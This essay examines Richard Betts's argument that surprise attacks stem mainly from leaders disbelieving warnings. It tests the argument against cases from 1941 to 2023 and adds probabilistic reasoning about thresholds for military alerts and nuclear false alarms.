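Officials can also disbelieve a clear, correct forecast. Grabo recalls a meeting where someone pointed out that analysts who worked from indications had correctly forecast both the North Korean attack of June 1950 and the Chinese intervention that autumn. A newcomer answered that they couldn't have done a very good job, "because no one believed you". Richard Betts would disagree with the newcomer. He has argued since the 1970s that the victims of surprise attacks usually had plenty of warning, and that the trouble lay mostly with leaders who didn't believe it or acted on it too late.

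### The argument

Betts wrote *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) soon after Congress had investigated the American intelligence agencies, when many reformers hoped that reorganising them would prevent the next failure. In the abstract, he attributes the major failures of attack warning mainly to leaders' psychology, and much less to analysts missing the relevant facts. Betts thinks that a failure of intelligence can't be separated from a failure of policy, because leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it.

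An essay on E-IR, a website about international relations, summarises the article's account of why failures happen. Some failures are partly an illusion, because people notice a disaster but not the many days on which intelligence worked. Others come from poor communication, when a report moves too slowly or its author can't persuade anyone that it matters. Betts considers these the most common, and inquiries usually try to fix them. But the most important cause, and the hardest to fix, is that people interpret new reports in light of what they already believe. A leader who is sure that an enemy is bluffing can see almost any troop movement as part of the bluff.

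Such beliefs survive partly because they are usually right. In a footnote, Betts quotes a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who retired in 1950 after 47 years. Worried colleagues had predicted war every year, and the researcher had always denied it. "I was only wrong twice," the researcher said. The denials were right about 96% of the time, but the two errors were the world wars. The researcher plainly had only the "normal theory" that Betts (1983) contrasts with "exceptional theory" in the subtitle of *Warning Dilemmas*.

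In *Surprise Despite Warning* (1980), Betts observed that most major wars since 1939 had begun with a surprise attack, and that most of the victims had substantial evidence of the attack beforehand. He complained that other writers asked how to collect better warning when they should have asked how to get governments to respond better to the warning they already had. He also criticized them for building theories on single cases and for treating surprise as all-or-nothing.

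Betts thinks surprise comes in degrees. His book *Surprise Attack*, as quoted in O'Rourke's 1983 review *Strategic Military Surprise/Surprise Attack*, defines surprise as the defender's unreadiness, which results from mistakes about "whether, when, where, and how the enemy would strike". A government can be right about some of these and wrong about others. It may expect a war this year but be wrong about the date, or know the date and put its army on the wrong road.

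The book also counts delay as a cause. O'Rourke quotes Betts as blaming leaders who are unwilling "to believe intelligence or to react to it with sufficient dispatch". A NATO study in the late 1970s found that full readiness would take most of a week after political leaders authorised mobilisation, which each member government had to do separately. Given ten days' warning, allies who spent five of them arguing would have been unready even if they all believed the warning. Betts's *Surprise Attack* therefore recommends measures, such as preparing firing positions in peacetime, that make existing forces usable at short notice and so help even a government that decides late.

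### Why Betts distrusts the usual remedies

After a disaster, governments often decide to assume the worst next time. Betts objects that treating every threat as serious makes the real ones harder to distinguish. According to O'Rourke, General MacArthur's Far East Command warned Washington more than 1,200 times between June 1949 and June 1950 that North Korea was about to attack. A service that warns so often is unlikely to miss an attack, but each new warning gives its readers little more to act on.

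The figure also creates a difficulty for Betts. A count of messages is a poor measure of evidence, because a general who sends three warnings a day tells the president almost nothing about any particular day. The large number of warnings in the files is therefore weak support for the claim, easy to make in hindsight, that Washington "had warning" in June 1950.

Another popular remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the majority. Listeners soon learn to discount someone whose job is to disagree, and the practice can also lend respectability to a bad argument. Several agencies can instead argue their cases in front of the president, but Betts notes that leaders who are not experts have trouble judging between experts who disagree, so they may choose the view that suits their policy. Merging the agencies removes the arguments, including the useful ones. In 2005 a presidential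 commission recommended new centres to pool analysis, and Betts replied in *Enemies of Intelligence* that these would reduce competition between analysts and create large new bureaucracies.

Leaders can go wrong by favouring either raw intelligence or finished analysis. A Senate committee criticised leaders for preferring the latest raw reports to considered analysis, a habit that had contributed to the American failure in the Cyprus crisis of 1974. By Betts's account, officials ignored raw indications before the 1973 Middle East war because analysts had concluded in finished reports that war was unlikely. A rule of always favouring one over the other would have helped in one crisis and hurt in the other.

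Betts also cites six reforms proposed for Israeli intelligence after the 1973 war, including a central evaluation unit and a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister. The United States already had, or had once had, a counterpart to each, and American intelligence also failed to foresee the war. This is good evidence that the six reforms are not sufficient, but it doesn't show that they are useless, because nobody knows how many other failures the American counterparts prevented.

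Throughout the argument about remedies, Betts likewise shows that each has drawbacks, but not that the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. Betts accepts that small reforms can make errors rarer, and concludes that people also need some "tolerance for disaster". The claim that some failures are inevitable is therefore quite modest, and few people would deny that doctors and fire brigades will sometimes fail too. The claim about leaders is bolder, and it depends on what happened in particular cases.

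### Stalin in June 1941

Germany attacked the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 with more than three million men, too many to hide. Winston Churchill had warned Stalin in April. Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo, had reported German plans, and a source in the German air ministry reported in mid-June that preparations were complete. Stalin wrote an obscenity on that last report. He had rejected his generals' proposal to strike first, and he forbade his troops to fire on German reconnaissance aircraft. Moscow did not send out an alert until the first hour of 22 June, and it told commanders to be ready but to avoid responding to provocation. Many units had not received the alert when the shelling began about three hours later.

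According to the publisher's summary of *Surprise Attack*, Stalin believed he could avert the attack by avoiding "provocative" defensive measures. This seems to be a different explanation from disbelief, because a leader might fully believe a warning and still hold back for fear of making things worse.

The rule for alerts that may provoke a war shows that the two explanations are connected. If the alert does little harm compared with the war, the threshold is roughly q/e, where q is the probability of war that the alert adds and e is the share of the loss it would prevent. Suppose Stalin put the chance of a German attack that summer at 20%, and thought that full deployment would prevent half the loss but add 15 percentage points to the chance of war. His threshold would have been 30%, above his estimate of 20%, so holding back made sense. If he had instead put the chance of attack at 80%,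 deployment could have added at most 20 points, because the chance of peace was only 20%. His threshold would then have been at most 40%, and he should have deployed.

If half the loss is preventable, fear of provocation can justify doing nothing only when the leader thinks the chance of attack is below two-thirds. Stalin's caution therefore depended on his belief that Germany would probably not attack that summer, or would at least negotiate first, which fits Betts's thesis well.

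It is less clear that Stalin ignored good advice. In March 1941 Filipp Golikov, the head of Soviet military intelligence, passed on many accurate reports of German preparations but concluded that talk of war that spring was probably British or German disinformation. Britain did want the Soviet Union in the war, so Stalin had some reason to suspect Churchill's motives. Barton Whaley argued in *Codeword Barbarossa* (1973) that German deception had also given Moscow a plausible reason for the army's presence in the east, which was to back up an ultimatum. People who expected an ultimatum also expected some notice before an attack.

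Golikov had a strong incentive to reach the conclusion Stalin preferred, since several of his predecessors had been shot. It would be odd to treat his report as the analysts' error alone. Betts's remark that analysis and decision influence each other applies here, but it also makes the thesis harder to test. If leaders are to blame both when they reject a good estimate and when they frighten analysts into writing a bad one, few failures will count against the thesis.

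Stalin did respond in part. During May and June the Soviet Union called up about 800,000 reservists and began moving armies west, but these steps were too slow and left the forward units badly exposed.

### Korea in November 1950

By late November 1950, the American failure to halt short of the Chinese border was largely a case of ignored warnings, as it is often described. In October, though, the intelligence agencies were wrong too. *Perceptions and Reality* (Rose 2001), an article in the CIA's journal, traces their estimates week by week. On 12 October the CIA judged that full-scale Chinese intervention was "not probable" in 1950 unless the Soviet Union decided on a global war.

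The CIA was right that Moscow was cautious. Stalin had just asked Mao Zedong not to launch a large offensive against American troops. But the agency assumed that Moscow made Beijing's decisions, and on 13 October the Chinese leadership decided to intervene even without Soviet military support. By Rose's dates, Chinese armies were crossing into Korea that day and the next. American intelligence had reports of more than 300,000 Chinese troops near the border, and on 15 October a report that some were moving into Korea. The intelligence chiefs in Washington and Tokyo did not alert President Truman or General MacArthur, who met on Wake Island that day.

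The leaders had made their own mistake earlier. Before the landing at Inchon in September, the National Security Council had decided that MacArthur could advance north as long as there was no threat of major Chinese or Soviet intervention. Nobody said how probable intervention had to be before it counted as a threat. By early October China had threatened, both publicly and through several ambassadors, to intervene, so the condition was already broken if read literally. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, told reporters that intervention would be "sheer madness". In practice, anyone who wanted to stop the advance had the burden of proof, and MacArthur, who wanted to continue, was the main judge of whether they had met it.

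*Bayes Theorem at the CIA* (sewardlee337, 2020) describes how the CIA in 1968 re-examined the 1950 evidence on Chinese intervention using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new information arrives. An imaginary analyst starts on 15 September 1950 with a 10% chance that China will send more than 100,000 troops to fight, a 30% chance of a smaller intervention and a 60% chance of none. The CIA derived these figures from the wording of reports at the time. It then estimated how likely each new report would have been under each of the three possibilities. By mid-November the chance of large-scale intervention had risen to 75%. Moving from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 3 to 1 requires evidence that is, taken together, 27 times as likely if a large intervention is coming as if it isn't.

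Grabo thinks the warning analysts who had done the most thorough research would have given higher odds, perhaps as high as 5 to 1, or about 83%. Neither figure is a record of what anyone believed in 1950. Grabo warns that such replays tend to leave out the irrelevant reports and the pressure that real analysts faced, which makes the right answer look more obvious than it was. Her guess has the same weakness, and she belonged to the group whose judgment it makes look better.

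The difference between the two estimates hardly matters for the decision. At 3 to 1, halting the advance was worthwhile unless a needless halt would do more than three times as much harm as a timely one would prevent. At 5 to 1, the threshold was five times. Britain had suggested stopping well short of the border and creating a buffer zone. That would have given up part of North Korea, at least for a while, and annoyed MacArthur. It is hard to see how anyone could have considered this several times worse than a major defeat, so the people in charge must have thought intervention much less likely than 75%.

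Even without wishful thinking, they may have revised their beliefs too slowly. The CIA article *Theorem for Prediction* describes experiments at the University of Michigan in which students became more confident as evidence accumulated, but by less than Bayes' theorem justified. An official who started at 10% in September and multiplied the odds by 5 when the evidence called for 27 would have reached only 36% by mid-November.

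Ovodenko's *(Mis)interpreting Threats* (2007) gives some support to this reading. Contrary to most accounts, officials who doubted that China would intervene grew more worried as threats and intelligence came in. A few people in the State Department objected to approaching the Yalu at all. But the prevailing view, which Ovodenko attributes to the CIA as a whole and to hawks in the State Department, did not change. Cohen's *The Chinese Intervention in Korea, 1950* (1988) likewise describes "anxious listeners" in Washington questioning MacArthur's intelligence staff on 16 November, while his forces prepared for the final push.

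Officials' worries did not lead to an order. The political scientist Richard Neustadt later found that Truman's senior advisers had been uneasy about how MacArthur had spread out his forces, but that each thought it was someone else's place to raise it with the president. So by mid-November the government had a formal warning and growing doubts, but nobody was prepared to act on either. Betts's thesis fits November better than October, when the estimates that reached top officials were mostly wrong.

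### Whether the victims really had good warning

In *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987), Ariel Levite disputed the first step of the argument by comparing Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later. The Americans had little intelligence pointing to Hawaii in 1941. Before Midway, naval codebreakers worked out that Japan was going to attack there and roughly when, and Admiral Chester Nimitz sent three carriers to wait for the Japanese fleet. Levite concluded that writers such as Betts exaggerate how good the warnings were, and that leaders respond when they receive a good one.

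Betts (1989), in *Surprise, Scholasticism, and Strategy*, answered Levite. They disagree partly because they define surprise differently. Levite's definition, quoted in another Israeli scholar's reply to Gat, is based on "a sudden realization", in essence the discovery that one's view of the threat was wrong. Betts defines surprise by how ready the defender is. A government that expected war but mistook the date was clearly surprised in Betts's sense, but perhaps not in Levite's. Because they count different cases as surprise, they are likely to find different causes for it.

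Levite is persuasive about Pearl Harbor. In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, an attack on Oahu still looked very unlikely two days beforehand, so a leader who thought it unlikely was reading the evidence correctly. But the comparison with Midway changes two things at once, because Nimitz had better intelligence and the country was already at war. An admiral in wartime doesn't have to believe that peace is about to end, and nobody will accuse him of provoking the enemy. Levite's view also has trouble explaining why Charles Allen's good evidence about Kuwait did not persuade the White House in July 1990.

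In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl takes a middle position. He agrees with Betts that governments often have strategic warning and seldom act on it, but he thinks they do act when the warning is specific and tactical, if leaders are willing to listen. Many of his examples are terrorist plots, including ones that the police stopped. Burkett (2017), in *Constructing Cassandra*, reviews the book among attempts to improve on the classic works by Betts and by Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote the best-known study of Pearl Harbor.

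The attacks of 11 September 2001 fit this account. According to the essay on E-IR, Presidents Clinton and Bush and their top advisers knew that Osama bin Laden was dangerous. A briefing on 6 August 2001 told Bush that bin Laden was determined to attack in the United States, but the Cabinet-level meeting on a new policy towards al-Qaeda took place only on 4 September. These leaders believed the general warning, but it wasn't enough to make them hurry. They had no date, flight number or name that somebody could have acted on that morning.

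The Cuban missile crisis shows another reason leaders want specific evidence. A president may be convinced by a 70% probability but still need stronger evidence to satisfy allies and voters. In August 1962 John McCone, the director of the CIA, told President Kennedy privately that he suspected the Soviet Union of preparing to put offensive missiles in Cuba. In September the intelligence agencies formally judged this unlikely. Grabo argues that very little would have changed if they had judged it nearly certain. Kennedy needed hard evidence to confront Moscow and to justify his actions to the American public and the world. Photographs taken in October gave him that evidence.

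Grabo also reports research by Roger Hilsman and Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, on which intelligence products policy officials trusted. They trusted basic facts most and estimates least, probably because they felt they could speculate as well as the analysts. A strategic warning is an estimate of what someone else will decide, so it is the kind of intelligence that policy officials trust least.

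Dahl accurately describes how leaders behave, but his findings are a poor guide to how they should behave when an army is massing. The police can arrest a bomber an hour after a tip. A country that needs days to mobilise can't wait for that kind of evidence, and Grabo, in *Strategic Warning*, doubts it will arrive. If leaders respond only to tactical warning, the countries slowest to mobilise will usually respond too late.

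### What failures alone can teach

Steve Chan raised a more general objection in his 1979 article *The Intelligence of Stupidity*. Scholars of warning had mostly studied failures, and studying only failures can't show what causes them. To learn whether disbelief leads to surprise, they would also have to know how often leaders disbelieved warnings that turned out to be false.

Suppose leaders dismissed the warnings before nine of ten surprise attacks, and also dismissed 90 of 100 warnings that came to nothing. They were equally sceptical in both groups, so their scepticism doesn't explain why the attacks succeeded while other threats faded. They were also right about 90 of the 99 warnings they dismissed. Disbelief will look like the cause to someone who studies only the ten attacks, because that person will see the nine mistakes but not the 90 correct dismissals.

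Hindsight makes this worse. In 1972 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow. When the same people later tried to remember their estimates, they tended to recall giving higher chances than they actually had to the things that happened. Officials and historians looking back at a surprise attack are likely to overestimate how strong the warnings seemed beforehand.

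Chan's objection weakens the claim that disbelief causes surprise, but it doesn't show that the disbelief was wise. In the example above, suppose a timely response saves 20 times what a needless one costs. If leaders had acted on all 99 of the warnings they dismissed, they would have made 90 needless responses and nine timely ones, and the timely ones would have saved as much as 180 needless responses cost. Leaders could therefore have been right 91% of the time and still have had the wrong policy. To support that criticism, however, Betts would need to show that the costs were this unequal. He would also need the number of false warnings, which the history of the attacks alone can't provide.

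### Ukraine in 2022

Several governments faced the same Russian buildup before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and judged it differently. The Cipher Brief's *What Hamas Attacks and Aristotle Can Teach Today's Intelligence Chiefs* notes that the invasion surprised France and Germany but not American and British intelligence. The American and British governments believed their own services, warned their allies and published much of what they knew. So leaders do sometimes accept a strategic warning months ahead, even of a major war in Europe.

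In France the error seems to have begun with the analysts. General Thierry Burkhard, head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options. The analysts were largely right about the cost. But like the American sceptics of 1968, they reasoned that an invasion would be irrational and gave too little weight to the army on the border. Betts would recognise the preconception, but President Macron did not ignore a warning from French intelligence, because it gave him none. To act on the American warning, he would have had to trust the Americans' judgment over that of his own officials.

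Ukraine's government received the American warnings but played them down in public. In January 2022 President Volodymyr Zelensky asked Western leaders not to spread panic, and Ukraine ordered general mobilisation only after the invasion had begun. Explaining the choice to *The Washington Post* that August, Zelensky said open talk of invasion would have cost the country $7 billion a month from the previous October. Over four months that comes to $28 billion, about a seventh of Ukraine's annual output.

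If Zelensky's explanation is accurate, he held back more because of the harm an alert would do than because he disbelieved the warning. A leader can think an invasion fairly likely and still judge that raising the alarm would wreck the economy before any fighting began. But Zelensky gave this explanation after the invasion, when it was more comfortable to say that he had weighed the harm than that he had doubted the warning. His government may have done some of both. Ukraine did move aircraft and air defences shortly before the first strikes, which suggests that at least its commanders took the danger seriously.

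The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* is harsher on the allies. It calls the warnings "correct and early" and says the response was neither, since NATO strengthened its forces only once the war had started. That is too sweeping. Britain sent anti-tank missiles in January, the United States moved some troops to eastern Europe before the invasion, and the published intelligence helped the allies agree quickly on sanctions. But none of this stopped the attack, and larger deliveries of weapons came only later. Even the best-warned government was partly surprised, because American intelligence was right about whether, when and where Russia would strike but badly wrong about how the fighting would go, expecting Kyiv to fall quickly.

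### Israel in October 2023

The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 fits Betts's account less well. In an IDF study of July 2025, the retired intelligence colonel Itai Shapira attributes the surprise "first and foremost" to a failure of intelligence to warn. He adds that intelligence officers and the army's senior command both failed to notice that their ideas about Hamas, and about Israel's power to deter it, no longer fitted the facts. Throughout 2023 Israeli agencies judged that deterrence was weakening, according to The Cipher Brief, yet this did not lead them to question their beliefs about Hamas.

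Most of the warnings from junior analysts and border sentries did not reach political leaders. The night before the attack, officers noticed and discussed unusual signs in Gaza but found more reassuring explanations for them. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office says he first heard of the danger at 6.29 in the morning, as the attack began, so by its account he had no earlier warning to disbelieve.

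The politicians still had some influence on what the analysts looked for. The government was preoccupied with Iran, Lebanon and the West Bank, and for years it had let Qatari money into Gaza because it believed Hamas preferred quiet. Hanauer and Connell (2024) put political priorities first in their title, *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*. As in Moscow in 1941, though without the terror, leaders and analysts shared a belief, and it is hard to say which group got it from the other.

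There is also less evidence about the politicians than about the army. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* reported in October 2024 that Netanyahu and his allies had refused to set up an official commission of inquiry while the war in Gaza continued. The army investigated itself, and Shapira's study covers the military rather than ministers. Official findings that put most of the blame on intelligence officers partly reflect who was investigated.

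### Different failures behind the same surprise

Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, proposes rating the warnings in such cases on three dimensions rather than calling each one simply a success or a failure. The analytical dimension is how accurate and timely the judgment was, the process dimension is how well it was communicated, and the political dimension is how receptive decision-makers were. Her cases are Britain's response to COVID-19 and the European Union's warnings before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The same dimensions separate the cases above fairly clearly.

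| Case | Was the judgment right? | Did it reach the leaders? | Did they accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, June 1941 | Many accurate reports, but a misleading official conclusion | Yes | No |
| United States in Korea, October 1950 | Mostly wrong | Key reports did not | Leaders shared the error |
| United States in Korea, mid-November 1950 | The interagency committee was right, the CIA as a whole doubtful | Unclear who read it | Worried, but gave no order |
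| France, February 2022 | No, though the allies' warning was right | Yes, both views | Apparently preferred the French view |
| Ukraine, February 2022 | Yes, from the United States and Britain | Yes | In part |
| Israel, October 2023 | Right among some junior staff, wrong at the top | No | They never received it |

Stalin is the clearest example of the leader Betts describes, followed by the Americans in mid-November 1950. In the other cases the leaders were misinformed or uninformed, or had a reason other than disbelief to hold back. Six entries chosen for their fame can't show how common each pattern is, which is Chan's objection again, but they make it unlikely that leaders' disbelief alone explains most surprises. Preconceptions appear in nearly every row, but analysts held them about as often as presidents did.

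A government therefore needs to know which part failed before it changes anything. More receptive ministers would have made little difference in Israel on the night of 6 October, because the warning never reached them. Kyiv already had an accurate forecast from Washington, so it needed a response it could afford more than it needed better analysis. Governments tend to replace the head of intelligence in either case. KCSI's *Born to Warn* notes that the military intelligence chiefs of both Israel and France lost their posts after these two surprises. Their services had misjudged the enemy, so the dismissals at least targeted the part that had failed. But a new intelligence chief could not have helped Truman's advisers decide which of them should speak to the president.

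## Matching the evidence required to the response

How much evidence of an attack officials need depends on the response they are considering. Bombing an airfield requires far better evidence than photographing it. Officials who argue about whether the evidence is good enough often have only one response in mind, usually a major one. Grabo thinks officials are most receptive to an early, weak warning when they can take a preliminary step, such as a diplomatic approach, with little risk or commitment. They are less receptive when they would have to move forces or call up reservists. She is describing what officials do, but it is also roughly what they should do.

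### A ladder of responses

Imagine a government that fears an attack by its neighbour. It can fly extra reconnaissance, mobilise some of its reserves, or strike the neighbour's forces first, and each step includes the ones before it. As in the basic formula, B is what a step saves if an attack comes, and C is what it wastes if none does. The figures are invented.

| Response | B | C | Threshold compared with doing nothing | Threshold compared with the previous step |
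|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra reconnaissance | 99 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Partial mobilisation | 180 | 20 | 10% | 19% |
| Pre-emptive strike | 600 | 900 | 60% | about 68% |

The government should use the last column. Reconnaissance already saves 99, so mobilising adds only 81 to the saving while adding 19 to the waste, which gives 19/(81 + 19), or 19%. A strike adds another 420 to the saving and 880 to the waste, which gives 880/(420 + 880), or about 68%.

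Officials who compare each step only with doing nothing will act too drastically. At a 15% chance of attack, mobilisation looks worthwhile because it has an expected gain of 10, but reconnaissance alone would gain 14. At 64%, a strike gains 60 and mobilisation gains 108. A general who wants to strike can truthfully say that it would be better than doing nothing, even when the alternative being proposed is mobilisation.

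A middle step is valuable only if it does enough good. If mobilisation saved 100 instead of 180, it would never be the best choice, and the government should go straight from reconnaissance to a strike at about 64%. With the figures in the table, though, a government with no plan for partial mobilisation would lose a great deal. At a 50% chance of attack, mobilisation gains 80, while reconnaissance gains only 49 and a strike loses 150.

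The table doesn't show that reconnaissance can change the probability of attack. Suppose the chance of attack is 10%, and a flight would photograph suspicious preparations nine times in ten if an attack is coming and one time in ten if it isn't. Suspicious photographs then raise the chance to 50%, which is enough to justify mobilising, and reassuring ones lower it to about 1%.

It also leaves out whether a government can undo a step. At 70%, a strike gains 150 and mobilisation 120, so the strike comes out ahead in the table, but mobilisation can be reversed by sending the reservists home. If tomorrow's photographs will show whether an attack is coming, the government can mobilise today and strike tomorrow only if it has to. That plan is better than striking today unless a day's delay would cut the saving from 600 to less than about 223. The 68% threshold is right only if the government must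 strike now or not at all. If better evidence will arrive in time, the threshold for an irreversible step should be higher.

### Cuba, 1962

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union was secretly moving nuclear missiles to Cuba. In Grabo's view, even a correct estimate that September could not have let President Kennedy act without hard evidence. That is persuasive for a blockade or an air strike, but much less persuasive for reconnaissance, which was how Kennedy would get the hard evidence.

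Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction* describes how the CIA, in 1967, retrospectively applied Bayes' theorem to what its analysts had known. The odds started at 10 to 1 against missiles in Cuba in January 1962. By mid-September they were 3 to 1 against (Grabo says "more than 3 to 1"), and by the end of the first week of October they were even. As probabilities, these are about 9%, 25% and 50%.

Each piece of evidence was weak. The analysts judged signs of friction between Fidel Castro and Moscow to be 1.2 times as likely if no missiles were coming as if they were. Reports that a Cuban leader had boasted of Cuba becoming the "buckle" in a belt of bases were 1.5 times as likely if missiles were coming, but the analysts thought the reports only 50% reliable. There were few such items, so the result depended heavily on the starting odds. An analyst who began at 30 to 1 against would have reached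 only 3 to 1 against by October. Zlotnick suggests that the most an analyst could usefully do might be to tell officials how far the odds had moved, which was by a factor of three in the three weeks after mid-September.

Even a one-in-four chance of nuclear missiles 90 miles from Florida was a strong reason to look harder, but the government had just cut back its reconnaissance. Holland (2005) reconstructs the decision in *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*. On 30 August an American U-2 spy plane had strayed over Soviet territory, and on 9 September another was lost over China. Cuba now had anti-aircraft missiles that could shoot one down. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, feared that losing a plane would bring demands at home for an invasion and condemnation abroad while he was trying to negotiate over Berlin. On 10 September he and McGeorge Bundy, the national security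 adviser, replaced a planned flight over the island with four more cautious ones, two that stayed outside Cuban airspace and two that crossed only small parts of it. The CIA also called off flights when forecasters expected more than 25% cloud, so the four missions took weeks.

Recognisable missile equipment reached San Cristóbal, in western Cuba, on 17 or 18 September. More informants reported missiles there, and at a meeting on 9 October the White House approved a flight to check (the National Security Archive has published a participant's notes of the meeting). The plane flew on 14 October, and analysts found the missiles in its photographs the next day.

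A correct estimate in September could therefore have made Rusk's restrictions hard to defend, even though it would not have justified an attack. The government might then have found the missiles up to four weeks sooner, although bad weather could have reduced that gain. Rusk's fear of an incident was reasonable. Caddell (2017), in *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba*, cites the U-2 shot down over the island on 27 October as proof that collecting intelligence carries its own risks. But officials in September seem to have weighed the risk of flying much more carefully than the risk of not knowing whether missiles were there.

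Kennedy took other modest steps before he had proof. On 7 September he asked Congress for authority to call up 150,000 reservists, according to Real Time 1960s' *JFK Boosts Ready Reserves as International Tension Mounts*. He wanted only stand-by authority, and Time's *The Small Type* reported that his aides said it had more to do with Berlin than with Cuba. He also publicly warned Moscow against putting offensive missiles in Cuba. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick thinks Kennedy hoped this would dissuade the Soviet leaders, but Nikita Khrushchev had decided in May to send the missiles. The warnings required little of Kennedy when he gave them, but they committed him to act if missiles turned up.

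The photographs proved that the missiles were in Cuba, but Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which he could tighten or lift, over an air strike because he didn't know how Moscow would respond to one. Even so, he later put the odds of war during the crisis at between one in three and even, as Hellman recalls in a chapter on nuclear risk. Certainty about the missiles was not enough to justify the most drastic response, because so much of the harm it could cause depended on what Khrushchev would do next.

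### False alarms of a nuclear attack

For most military warnings, a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, but the reverse is true for the decision to launch nuclear missiles. A country that launches because of a false alarm starts the war it feared, whereas one that waits for the first explosions loses some of its weapons but can usually still retaliate, especially from submarines. If a mistaken launch would do 1,000 times as much harm as a delay, launching is justified only when the probability that the attack is real is at least 99.9%.

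No single warning system can supply evidence that strong. Suppose a system shows a convincing but false attack once a year, and the chance of a real one is 1 in 1,000 a year. Then only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. Suppose a second, independent system always detects real attacks and wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000. When both systems report an attack, the chance that it is real is still only about 50%.

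The United States handled such alarms in stages. Officers at its warning centres first held a conference to evaluate the signal. If they couldn't dismiss it, they held a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior commanders and could put bomber crews on alert. The last stage was a missile attack conference, which would have included the president. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported in October 1980 that 147 false alarms in 18 months had been serious enough to need evaluation. A handful reached the second stage and none reached the third.

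On 9 November 1979, data from an exercise simulating a Soviet attack got into the live warning system, and screens at several command posts showed a massive missile launch. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers meanwhile checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles, so the alarm was over within minutes.

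On 3 June 1980, screens showed two missiles approaching, then 200, then none, and the numbers differed between command posts. A faulty computer chip was inserting digits into messages that should have read zero. Bomber crews started their engines, then shut them down after the radars and satellites showed no missiles. The same fault caused another alert three days later.

The response in both cases fitted the evidence. A real attack could have destroyed the bombers on the ground within minutes, so starting their engines was worthwhile even if an attack was very unlikely, and the crews could switch them off again. The checks worked because the exercise data and the faulty chip had not affected the sensors themselves.

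On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, was on duty when a new satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Ground radars could not yet have detected them, so he had no second source to check the report against. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real American attack would begin with hundreds of missiles, not five, and partly because he distrusted the new system. The system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. Petrov later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. He could not launch anything himself, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. But his reasoning was sound, because he considered how likely the Americans would be to launch only five missiles if they were starting a war.

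*What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren, 2013) includes retaliation against an imaginary attack among the ways a nuclear war could have begun, and estimates the chance of a war by any route over 66 years at more than 50%. No such war occurred, so the estimate has to rely on judgments about how close the near misses came. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 seem to have come less close than people often suppose, because each ended well short of a decision to launch.

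### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001 the CIA told Vice President Dick Cheney that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Cheney replied that if there was a 1% chance the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". He reportedly added that the issue was the response, not the analysis. Suskind relied largely on unnamed officials, so the exact words are uncertain.

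This is partly sensible, because the possible loss of a city justifies expensive precautions even at a 1% chance. Grabo notes that telling a president that a nuclear attack "cannot be totally discounted" would be an extremely grave warning, and that American intelligence never went that far even during the Cuban missile crisis.

In the invented ladder, a government that treats a 1% chance of attack as a certainty would choose the worst of the three responses. At 1%, reconnaissance breaks even, mobilisation has an expected loss of 18, and a strike has an expected loss of 885. If the attack were certain, the strike would gain 600 and be the best choice.

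Cheney might answer that a nuclear weapon raises the stakes. If every saving in the ladder were 100 times as large and the waste stayed the same, a 1% chance would justify mobilisation but still not a strike, which would require a chance of about 2%. If the savings were 1,000 times as large, 1% would justify the strike too. Stakes that high are conceivable, but a government that applied the rule to 100 unrelated threats, each with a 1% chance, would fight about 99 needless wars to prevent one attack. Some of those wars would probably create new threats.

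The government's response to the scientists was much more moderate than the doctrine. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, flew to Pakistan and pressed its president to investigate, and Pakistani officials detained and questioned the scientists. These steps were minor compared with the possible loss and could produce better evidence.

Suskind and others link the doctrine to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The doctrine may have made officials more willing to invade, but it can't fully explain the decision, because those who believed the mistaken October 2002 intelligence estimate didn't need a 1% rule to take the threat seriously.

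### Depending less on warning

A government can also prepare for an attack that nobody foresees. Grabo points out that the navy could have dispersed its ships from Pearl Harbor as a routine precaution. This would have saved the fleet even if every judgment about Japan had been wrong. Betts calls this kind of precaution hedging in the title of *Hedging Against Surprise Attack* (1981). Examples include changes to the terrain and the firing positions that Betts wanted NATO to prepare in peacetime.

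The basic formula applies to hedges too. If attacks come once in 100 years and a hedge would prevent a loss of 200, the hedge is worth up to 2 a year.

Hedges also raise the threshold for later alerts, because they reduce the losses an alert could prevent. If prepared positions halved the benefit that mobilisation adds in the ladder, the threshold for mobilising would rise from 19% to about 32%. The government would then mobilise less often for attacks that never came. If the positions also shortened mobilisation time, the government could wait for better evidence.

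In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, the economist Thomas Schelling made a similar argument about nuclear forces. He wanted them to be able to survive an attack, so that they would not have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when a warning came. Hiding missiles in submarines makes it much safer to wait and find out whether an alarm is false, though it doesn't make false alarms any rarer.

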